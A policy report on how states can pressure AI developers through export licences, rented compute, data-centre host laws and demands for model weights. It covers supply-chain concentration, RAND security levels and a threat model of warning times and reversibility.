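# Protecting AI chips, computing capacity and model weights from coercion by states

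## Chips, compute and model weights, and how states gain power over them

Companies that develop advanced AI depend on specialised chips, the data centres where those chips run, and safe custody of the trained model. A government can interfere with any of these without using force. It can refuse an export licence, order a cloud provider to drop a customer, blacklist a company, demand its records or pressure its staff. The government may be foreign or the company's own, and it usually acts under ordinary law.

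Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best AI models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the few states where the developers are based have shown both the legal power and the will to take it away. Control over chips and data centres gives a state similar leverage over the developers themselves. The amount of leverage depends on how soon losing access would harm a developer and whether it could get equivalent chips or computing capacity elsewhere.

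### One model, from chip order to service

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Analysts use one of these chips, the H100 from the American company Nvidia, as a unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converts other chips to this unit in its *AI Chip Owners* database by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it ignores differences in memory and software.

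Nvidia and a few other firms, such as Google, Amazon and AMD, design the chips used to train AI models. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, prints the designs onto silicon wafers to make the logic, the part of the chip that computes. It uses machines from the Dutch company ASML, which draw the finest features with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the logic. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a step known as advanced packaging. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A server maker assembles the finished chips into machines, and it can take weeks or months after delivery to get a cluster working.

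The developer probably will not own that cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Compute means the installed computing capacity a developer can use, whether it owns or rents it. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.19 million, each uncertain by several hundred thousand either way. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab own enormous numbers of chips. Among independent developers, only xAI owned most of the compute it used, and SpaceX has since bought xAI.

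Training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026). Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers learned in the process. Whoever has the weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish their weights so that others can run the model without the developer's involvement. The weights of the top open-weight models total around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Custody of the weights is the power to decide who can copy, run, change or delete them.

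The developer copies the weights onto many clusters to serve the model to users. A few GPUs can run one copy, but a popular service needs many. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it used about as much compute to run models as it did for research and training.

Several states have power over this arrangement. The developer's home state is the one whose law governs it as a company, and the host state is where the chips or data centres stand. When the developer rents compute, the cloud provider also has a home state, which may be a third country. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that Chinese AI companies accessed roughly a fifth of China's compute supply remotely in November 2026, much of it in South-East Asian data centres. The host state for those chips might be Malaysia, while China has authority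 over the user and the United States over the chip's designer.

### What the developer loses, and how fast

If a developer's supply of new chips stops, the chips it already has keep working and its service can continue without interruption. But the developer falls further behind as others add chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's installed capacity grows at that pace while one developer's stands still, the developer's share falls to two-fifths of its former size within a year. The developer cannot simply buy elsewhere, because key components are scarce. Packaging capacity ran short in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI expects to remain short through 2027. The three memory makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly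 offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including EUV machines.

An interruption can reach the developer as a higher price or as a missing part, and a short piece of economics separates the two. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes $C$ for the cost of making one unit of a product, and $p_i$ and $x_i$ for the price and quantity of input $i$ in it. The input's share of cost is then

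$$\theta_i = \frac{p_i x_i}{C}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i .$$

The second equation means that a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by $\theta_i$ per cent. Gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts, has a $\theta$ close to zero. Its price could multiply without chip buyers noticing, but a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make those chips. Memory, by contrast, made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a 10 per cent rise in its price adds nearly 7 per cent to that cost. A rise in the price of memory can therefore hurt a developer, as can a shortage.

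A state can cut off the compute a developer rents by ordering the cloud provider to suspend the developer's account. The provider can do this without moving any hardware, and training and services then stop, perhaps within hours. The chips stay in place, so the provider can restore access just as quickly. A developer that owns its chips doesn't depend on a cloud provider, but its data centres still stand on some state's territory and draw power from a local grid.

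Model weights are stored as a file, so a state can copy them without taking the original. The developer can still train and sell as before, but it permanently loses control over who else runs the model. Barnett points out that even a party that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. A developer can also lose access to its own weights if the only copies are in a data centre that a host state closes. A backup in another country largely solves this problem but adds another place from which the weights can leak.

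### How few suppliers there are

Akimitsu compares stages of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is calculated by squaring each supplier's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Most of the figures in the table are his. The statements on fabrication and Nvidia come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The memory shares come from the market analysts Counterpoint Research, as reported by SamMobile (2026), a Samsung news site.

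| Stage | Main holders | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% (Akimitsu) | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI) | – |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% (Akimitsu) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 50% and 33%, second quarter of 2026 (SamMobile) | 4,174 in 2025 |
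| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | over 60% of installed AI computing power (Stanford HAI) | – |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | 63% together (Akimitsu) | 1,410 |

Akimitsu also gives Taiwan 92 per cent of leading-edge logic fabrication, but that figure goes back to a 2021 source, so the newer, vaguer statement about TSMC is safer. A stage can also be concentrated without being short of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips took only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. They could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more, which would help in a shortage but not against a government with authority over the factory.

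Samsung's share of the high-bandwidth memory market was 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and more than doubled in a year, but the same three companies still supply the market. A fourth supplier could come from China, where CXMT makes ordinary memory chips. CXMT's share of the wider memory market rose from 4 to 10 per cent over the same year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make, so this growth does not guarantee that CXMT will be able to supply it.

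Published figures for chip design differ. Akimitsu cites analysts who give a single firm about 86 per cent of the supply of accelerators, well above Nvidia's share of installed computing power in the table. The higher figure probably leaves out most of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Shipments of these chips are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Google's shipments, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

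For someone worried about state pressure, cloud is more concentrated than the table suggests, because a single government has authority over all three leading firms. If the three are counted as one holder, the index for cloud is at least 3,969, the square of their combined 63 per cent share. A competition authority, which counts the firms separately, may still consider cloud one of the healthier markets in the table. Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated under one government. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (the same three plus Meta and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. Akimitsu finds an even wider gap for the models themselves, where the index is near 500 when counted by developer and above 5,500, on provisional data for 2026, when counted by country.

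The amount of compute in each country is harder to establish. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. These shares come from a dataset of GPU clusters in which Epoch AI had found similar American and Chinese shares as of May 2025. The dataset covers only part of the world's chips. The memo's chart adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7, whereas Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million.

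In a newer count using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two counts use different methods, so the drop from 15 to 10 per cent is not evidence that China's share fell. Smuggling adds further uncertainty, as Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Two analysts who worked separately for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both estimated that the country has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including what it rents abroad, but they were confident in that number only to within an order of magnitude. On any of these counts the United States is far ahead, and Europe's share is small enough that most European developers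 of large models will depend on others for hardware or for permission to buy it.

China also has leverage further up the supply chain. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. In 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium exports, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Akimitsu argues that China's dominance has little to do with geology, since gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores found in many places. China built the refineries, and others could do the same, but it would take them time. A chokepoint in the strict sense is a stage that few firms or states control and that others cannot quickly replace.

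### What counts as coercion

State coercion is a state's use or threat of harm to make someone do, or stop doing, something. The target can avoid or end the harm by complying with the state's demand. Here the term covers only means short of armed force.

Coercion requires both parts of the definition. A host state that tells a data-centre operator to cut off a developer until the developer blocks some feature of its chatbot is coercing the developer. A state that refuses chips to a rival's laboratories only so that they will have fewer chips is not coercing them, because nothing they could do would lift the refusal. Export controls on chips often have this purpose. But governments use the same means in both cases, and they can attach a condition to a refusal later. Secretly copying weights is not coercion either, because the state takes what it wants without needing anyone's cooperation.

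Under this definition, a coercive measure can be justified or unjustified, depending on the law behind it, its purpose, and what recourse the company has. A fine for breaking a safety law, for example, is coercive because it attaches a harm to a demand, but most people would want their government to be able to impose one.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling divided coercive threats into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to keep someone from starting something, as when a state tells a company it will lose its licence if it releases a model abroad. Compellence aims to make someone act, or stop what they are already doing, as when a state tells a company its servers will stay off until it hands over the user logs.

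Schelling thought compellence harder than deterrence, for reasons like these. A state that wants to deter can make its threat and wait for the other side to act, but a state that wants to compel has to set a deadline, or start the harm and keep it going, because otherwise the target can delay indefinitely. Complying with a deterrent threat is also easier to hide. A developer that never releases its model abroad can say that it never meant to, but if it hands over logs under pressure, its customers and other governments may see it give in. Finally, the target of a compellent threat needs to believe that the harm will stop once it complies and that no second demand will follow.

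A coercing state needs a harm it can stop once the developer complies, and chips, compute and weights differ in how well they provide one. Rented compute suits the purpose well because an official can have it turned off and back on within days. Halting chip deliveries works more slowly and gives the developer time to look for other suppliers, and resuming them does not restore the lost months of growth. Copying the weights does not work as a harm of this kind because nobody can credibly give a copy back. A state may still threaten to take or publish them, but it can carry out that threat only once. It is therefore more likely to demand the weights and use compute or chips to apply pressure.

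### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, examines why some states can do this and others cannot. Global networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can exploit others' dependence on it in two ways. It can cut them off from the hub (the chokepoint effect), and it can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every cell).

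One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace suspected terrorists' money, an example of the panopticon effect. In 2012, European Union rules required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, an example of the chokepoint effect.

A central position in a network is not enough to let a state watch others or cut them off. According to Farrell and Newman, the state must first have jurisdiction over the hub or physical access to it. Even if a firm dominates a market, only a government with authority over that firm can exploit its dominance. The state also needs domestic institutions that allow it to act, such as laws that let officials demand records or forbid dealings. In their account, the United States had what it needed to watch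 others through the internet, but its institutions and norms held it back from cutting them off.

Each effect also has its own requirements. A state can watch others through a hub only if the hub's operator holds revealing records, and this works best when those being watched don't know and so have no reason to go elsewhere. Cutting others off works only if they have no other route, and everyone notices immediately. The two effects also conflict, since a state that expels a customer from a hub can no longer watch that customer there.

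Woodward and Rogoyski apply the scheme to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. They describe the American order of June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide, as the closing of a chokepoint. The effect can work just as well one level down, at the data centre. Suppose a developer serves a whole region from a data centre in one state, and a ministry there orders the data-centre operator to suspend the service until the developer's chatbot stops answering questions about an election. The ministry has jurisdiction over the building and, if the law allows such orders, can act the same day. The order's effect on the developer depends on the last condition, because a developer with spare capacity in a neighbouring country can move the service there. The host state's order would then mainly hurt its own data-centre operator,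 which would lose a customer.

To illustrate the panopticon effect, suppose the same ministry asks only for the operator's customer records, which list how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how much electricity the machines draw. An official could infer from these that a large training run has begun and roughly how big it is, without access to the weights. This knowledge is useful in itself, and the ministry could also use it to time a suspension for the most damage. States can also watch users. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a state at the frontier could copy sensitive data that people in dependent countries send to its models.

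American experience with Chinese customers shows that a state can have jurisdiction over a hub and still see little of how it is used. The largest cloud companies all fall under US jurisdiction, yet ChinaTalk argued that Washington could not know how Chinese companies were using rented compute without a way to look into cloud providers' operations, such as a duty on providers to identify their customers. A US rule of 16 November 2026 on rented compute moves in that direction by treating a foreign data centre that will not answer questions about its customers as a potential violator. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

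Neither power is permanent. Woodward and Rogoyski expect coercion to drive its targets to other suppliers, and to do so faster each time a state repeats it. They cite satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny the GPS signal in a crisis was enough for Europe to pay for Galileo and China for BeiDou. Together with Russia's revival of its own system, these cost tens of billions of dollars. An AI developer's ability to switch suppliers varies greatly between stages of the supply chain. It may be able to rent from a second cloud provider within months, if one has chips free, but no second company makes EUV machines.

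## How a coercing state differs from a hacker as a threat

A threat model specifies who may attack, with what means and for what purpose, and which defences should hold. In the usual threat model for advanced AI, an intruder tries to copy the model weights in secret. This describes criminals and foreign spies well but is a poor fit for a ministry that sends the developer a written demand, because the ministry has no need to break in and may not want the weights at all.

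### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The researchers listed 38 methods of getting at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

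| Class | Example of an attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker working alone | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
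| OC5 | Leading cyber power on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

OC stands for operational capacity. The third class also includes disgruntled employees, who have far fewer resources but already have access.

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. To assign defences to levels, RAND asked the experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. A defence against a method belongs to the lowest level whose matching class scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a developer could be safe from criminals and still have no protection against these eight methods.

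RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states. The weights must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving users. Nobody may work near them unsupervised, and even people with permission must be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. Hardware and software should come from the developer or an extremely reliable source. The developer must verify the design of key hardware components by formal methods, which resemble mathematical proof. It must also guard against side channels, such as the time a computation takes, that can leak information. RAND also asks for eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3, and for the same protection as top-secret intelligence material.

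RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts thought the SL3 defences were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Work on the top level since 2025

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level, SL5, into something developers can build. It works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip providers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. An online copy (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026), updated in June, lists 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings,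 hardware and staffing, which need years of planning. The accompanying *Threat Model* expands RAND's list of what to protect to include research, software, and the model's inputs and outputs, and it aims to keep them intact and available as well as secret.

Government standards are at an earlier stage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda of a NIST workshop (2026) includes talks on the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3. The expected attackers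 have changed little, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) names highly capable nation-states and sophisticated insiders.

RAND has become more optimistic about securing data centres that run trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and argues that it can be built today with proven technologies. The design is for uses such as national security and emergency response, and does not cover training. It is also weaker evidence than a working site that has withstood attack.

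In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that no public statement settled how far developers had got in securing their systems. The speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. By that estimate, which is one person's guess and more than a year old, the labs were well short of the level meant for the strongest states.

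### Where the assumptions fail

RAND's researchers covered the theft and copying of weights but not availability, meaning whether the developer can still use them. Most of their discussion of states assumes a foreign nation acting in secret, but they warn that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil.

An intruder has to avoid notice, and many of the recommended defences depend on this. SL3, for example, calls for software that flags unusual behaviour and for honeypots, decoys that expose anyone who touches them. A state acting under its own law can tell the developer what it wants, though it may still keep the demand secret from everyone else if the law forbids the developer to disclose it.

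Locks, guards and passwords keep out people who lack permission, but a state may be able to give that permission. A host state can tell the data-centre operator to open the door, and the operator's guards will probably obey. A court can order the developer to decrypt a file. RAND notes that governments may also require suppliers by law to weaken their products, or may make secret agreements with them. SL5 calls for extremely reliable suppliers, but their own governments could still make them unreliable.

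The developer may also have a legal duty to comply. A security team can turn away a burglar, but it has to let officials in if the company's lawyers say their order is valid. RAND included two methods similar to this kind of coercion. "Organizational leverage" is financial or legal pressure on the company as a whole, and "organizationally approved access" is access gained with the knowing cooperation of the company's leaders. RAND's example of approved access is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic under court authority around 2000. At SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors, which can keep out a hostile shareholder but does not protect against a government with jurisdiction over the company.

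Attackers also can't be ranked on a single scale once legal power is taken into account. RAND's five classes form such a scale, with each class able to do everything the weaker ones can. A small country with few hackers might struggle to run even an OC4 operation, but if a developer rents a large data centre there, one official could have it closed in an afternoon. A much stronger cyber power with no authority over the developer, its suppliers or its staff would have to break in. To judge the danger from coercion, a developer therefore needs to know what each state has jurisdiction over, and gains little from knowing the size of its hacking budget.

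A thief who has copied the weights has what he wanted, whereas a state can return with another demand. For example, a ministry that makes a developer block its chatbot's answers about one election can come back the following year and ask for the names of users who tried to get around the block. The state can still threaten the data centre on its territory, and officials now know that the developer gives in. The first concession may therefore be much more harmful than it seems.

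Some precautions against theft make coercion easier. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, and at SL5 it puts security well ahead of availability. This makes sense when the worst outcome is a stolen copy, but it means a host state has fewer sites to close if it wants to cut the developer off from its own model.

Conventional security is still worth paying for. IAPS points out that weights are too large for anyone to memorise and hard for an intruder to smuggle out unnoticed. If a foreign state cannot steal the weights, it may have to demand them from the developer. Unlike the victim of an unnoticed theft, the developer may then be able to go to court, warn its customers or turn to its home government.

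### When the government that helps also applies the pressure

RAND found that SL5 would probably need government help, which assumes that the government is on the developer's side. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar but more tentative conclusion about algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind AI models. Protecting these from the strongest attackers might require shielded rooms, staff vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel. Some of these measures might be impossible without the state.

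The home government is the obvious source of help against a foreign intelligence service, but that help also gives it ways to pressure the developer when it wants something. Officials who vet the staff can withdraw a researcher's approval, and those who have inspected the site know where the weights are and who controls access to them. A developer that relies on the government for warnings about foreign spies also risks losing them if it refuses an unrelated request.

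The home state may have strong powers even if the developer never accepts its help. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, discusses the US Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. Read literally, the Act might let the government claim so much compute that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. Whether this would work in practice is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

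Government help can still be worth accepting despite these risks. A developer cannot recover a stolen copy of its weights, but it may be able to challenge its own government in court. The risk also depends on the kind of help. A government can share intelligence about likely intruders without having access to the weights, whereas government guards inside the data centre could be told to take them. If RAND's new design works as described, ordinary suppliers could provide more of the protection, although they are also subject to some state's law.

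### Theft, sabotage, war, regulation and coercion

Ordinary regulation is also coercive, but the state publishes the rule in advance, applies it to every company of the same kind and allows appeals. In the table below, targeted coercion means a demand on a particular developer that lacks some or all of these features.

| Threat | Aim | Visibility | Speed | Reversibility | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
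| Theft | Get a copy | Hidden, often for years | Long preparation, then fast copying | None | Security team, police, intelligence services |
| Sabotage | Damage or slow the developer | Damage may show, but its author usually hides | Sudden or gradual | Usually repairable at a cost | Security team, engineers, government |
| Armed attack | Destroy or seize | Open | Minutes to days | Rebuilding may take years | Armed forces and allies |
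| Ordinary regulation | Make all similar companies meet a rule | Public | Usually months or years of notice | Companies can comply or appeal, and the state can amend the rule | Companies, courts, legislators |
| Targeted coercion | Make one developer do or stop something | Clear to the developer, not always to others | Hours to months | The state can lift many harms but cannot undo disclosure | Executives, lawyers, courts, customers, other governments |

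This report does not cover armed attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates described in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026).

A developer's security team is trained to deal with theft and sabotage, but a coercive demand may go to a lawyer or a country manager who has never thought about model weights. Unlike a victim of theft, the developer can also refuse and bear the harm, and the state then has to decide whether to carry on.

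Sabotage and coercion can look alike from the outside. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a provider under pressure from its home state slows a foreign customer's service or quietly makes the model less accurate. If the customer never notices, this is sabotage, because the customer has received no demand to give in to. It becomes coercion once someone lets the customer know that changing its behaviour will improve the service. The provider can still publicly blame technical problems.

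Existing plans for interruptions may miss coercion too. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department required licences to provide two of Anthropic's models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from others, so it withdrew both models worldwide. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, companies' continuity plans had not covered this case. The plans dealt with providers that fail, but Anthropic was working normally and had to obey the law. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. A second supplier could have kept a customer running during that time, but a backup server at Anthropic would not have helped.

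### Four hard cases

Real measures often fall between these categories. The following cases are invented, except where they mention a real event for comparison.

A safety regulator might order a developer to recall a model or pay a large fine, without having published a standard or saying what would make the model safe enough to return. Such an order is coercive, but it can still be proper, since regulators sometimes discover a danger before they have written a rule about it. The missing standard becomes more worrying with time. If the regulator explains the fault, treats competitors with the same fault alike and soon sets a test, the recall comes close to ordinary regulation. If the conditions for return stay undefined, officials can demand anything, even things unrelated to safety. The June 2026 order had some of this ambiguity. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government published no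 criteria, although reports traced the order to a specific way around the models' safety guardrails, which the developer tightened before access returned.

A government in another country offers a developer ten years of cheap electricity if it builds a data centre there and keeps a copy of its weights inside. The developer would be no worse off if it refused, so this is an offer and not a threat. Three years later, with the data centre running, the government says it will end the cheap electricity unless it can inspect the weights. This is coercion, because the government is threatening to take away something the developer was entitled to. The subsidy created the leverage, even if nobody planned it. RAND's category of organisational leverage covers the deliberate version of this sequence, in which grants or investments look harmless at first and are later used to force access.

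Suppose an AI developer is buying 20,000 chips, and the export licence is four months late. The licensing office will not explain why. It may have a backlog, the state may have an unannounced policy of keeping chips from the developer's country, or an official may be waiting for the developer to offer something. Only the last is coercion. The developer can look for evidence by checking whether other applicants are waiting as long, whether anyone has hinted at a condition, and whether earlier delays ended after a concession. It should not put off its preparations until it knows the cause, because the chips are equally late in all three cases.

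An official might ask a developer, as a favour, to stop its chatbot from discussing a protest while the official's ministry is deciding whether the developer's new data centre can connect to the power grid. Even if nobody mentions the grid, this is coercion if the official means the developer to fear for its connection. It is a plain request if the official would accept a refusal. An outsider can rarely tell which it is. Gupta reports that Planet Labs, an American satellite company, withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. The request alone does not show that the company acted out of fear, since it may have agreed for its own reasons. A developer in this position can ask for the request in writing, with its legal basis. An official with a lawful order can easily provide this, but one relying on an unspoken threat may drop the matter.

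### A threat model for coercion

A developer can prepare for most of these cases without deciding what to call them. It needs to know what it could lose, who could take it, and how long it would have to react. The times below are rough estimates based on how each measure works, and a particular contract or law could change them a lot.

| Asset | Lever | State able to pull it | Warning time | Time until harm | Reversibility |
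|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Refuse or delay an export licence | Home state of the chip designer or of a key supplier | Months for an announced rule, none for a stalled licence | Months | Deliveries can resume, but lost growth remains |
| Rented compute | Order the provider to suspend the account | Provider's home state, host state | None to days | Hours | High |
| Owned data centre | Cut the power, withdraw a permit or seal the site | Host state | None to months | Hours after closure | High if the machines stay intact |
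| Permission to serve users | Ban the model or require a licence | Home state, states where users live | None to months | Hours to days | Service can return, but some customers may not |
| Secrecy of the weights | Demand a copy | Home state, any state where a copy is held | Days to months, longer if a court hears the case | As soon as the state has a copy | None |
| Customer records | Demand disclosure | Home state of the developer or cloud provider, host state | Days to months for the company, perhaps none for customers | As soon as officials have them | None |
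| Staff | Refuse visas, restrict travel or threaten prosecution | States where staff live, travel, hold citizenship or have family | Often none | Days to months | A visa can be restored, but someone who has resigned may not return |
| Sales and partnerships | Blacklist the developer | Home state, states with large markets | None to weeks | Days to months | Partial, because partners may stay away |

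For anything the developer can replace, the times give a simple measure of exposure. Let $W$ be the warning time, $H$ the time from the state's action until serious harm, and $R$ the time needed to get a substitute working, counted from the first warning. The gap is

$$G = R - (W + H).$$

If $G$ is zero or less, the developer can have the substitute running before the harm begins. If $G$ is positive, it is how long the developer would suffer. Suppose a cloud provider gives two days' notice, the developer can manage for one day after that, and finding equivalent compute takes 60 days. The gap is then 57 days. If the developer already has a contract with a provider under another government and can move in five days, the gap falls to two days, which makes the state's threat much weaker even though its legal power is unchanged.

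The same calculation applies to chips, over longer periods. If there are 30 days' warning, the shortage takes another 180 days to hurt, and finding another supply takes a year, the gap is 155 days. The calculation does not apply to the secrecy of weights or customer records, because no substitute can restore secrecy once it is lost. These have to be protected before a state demands them.

The developer should also sort the table by state, because a single government may control several rows, making the substitutes less independent than they look. A second American cloud provider is a good substitute if the first one fails, but not if the US government orders both to stop. A developer outside the United States may be subject to US authority over its chips and cloud provider, and to its own government's authority over its weights and most of its staff. A state with several means of pressure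 can start with a mild one, such as delaying a visa, and keep the others in reserve.

New technology could give states more ways to coerce developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for chips that would count their own operations and stop at a limit, or run only with a valid licence. Supporters want to use them to verify treaties and enforce regulation. The technology is immature, and one estimate cited in the paper is that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If a state could refuse to renew such licences, it could stop chips that a developer already owns, and the time until harm in the first row would shrink from months to perhaps days.

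## Pressure on the supply of chips

A government that wants to keep chips from a developer can usually do so by requiring the seller to get permission, which it can then refuse, delay or grant with conditions. The United States uses this power more than any other state, because American firms design most of the leading AI chips. China has also restricted the flow of American chips by discouraging its own companies from buying them.

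### Licences, foreign factories and machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers American export controls on chips. An exporter first checks whether its product is powerful enough to fall under the rules, then looks at the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these means that it needs a licence, it applies to BIS. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. A presumption of denial is the reverse. Under case-by-case review there is no presumption, so the exporter can't be sure of the outcome. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a new rule.

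The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. A year later, BIS switched to limiting performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, which is harder to design around. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China indirectly, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

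TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, so these controls would do little if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to some foreign-made goods if American technology, software or equipment went into making them. For example, if TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan, a Malaysian firm builds it into a server and a Brazilian company orders the server, the seller needs an American licence even though the goods never enter the United States. Foreign factories comply because they depend on American tools, software and customers.

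A developer cannot easily avoid this pressure by designing its own chip. Under a BIS rule of November 2026, a factory may need a licence to make an advanced processor for a designer from China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises chip factories to screen their customers again, checking each designer's location and ultimate parent company.

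States can also restrict the machines and materials used to make chips. In October 2023, the United States extended its controls to more equipment for making advanced chips, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions. Equipment controls work even more slowly than controls on finished chips, because a factory keeps the machines it has already bought. But those machines need maintenance, which gives the supplier's government some influence over them for years after the sale. China has similar influence over materials, through gallium and its export controls on rare earths.

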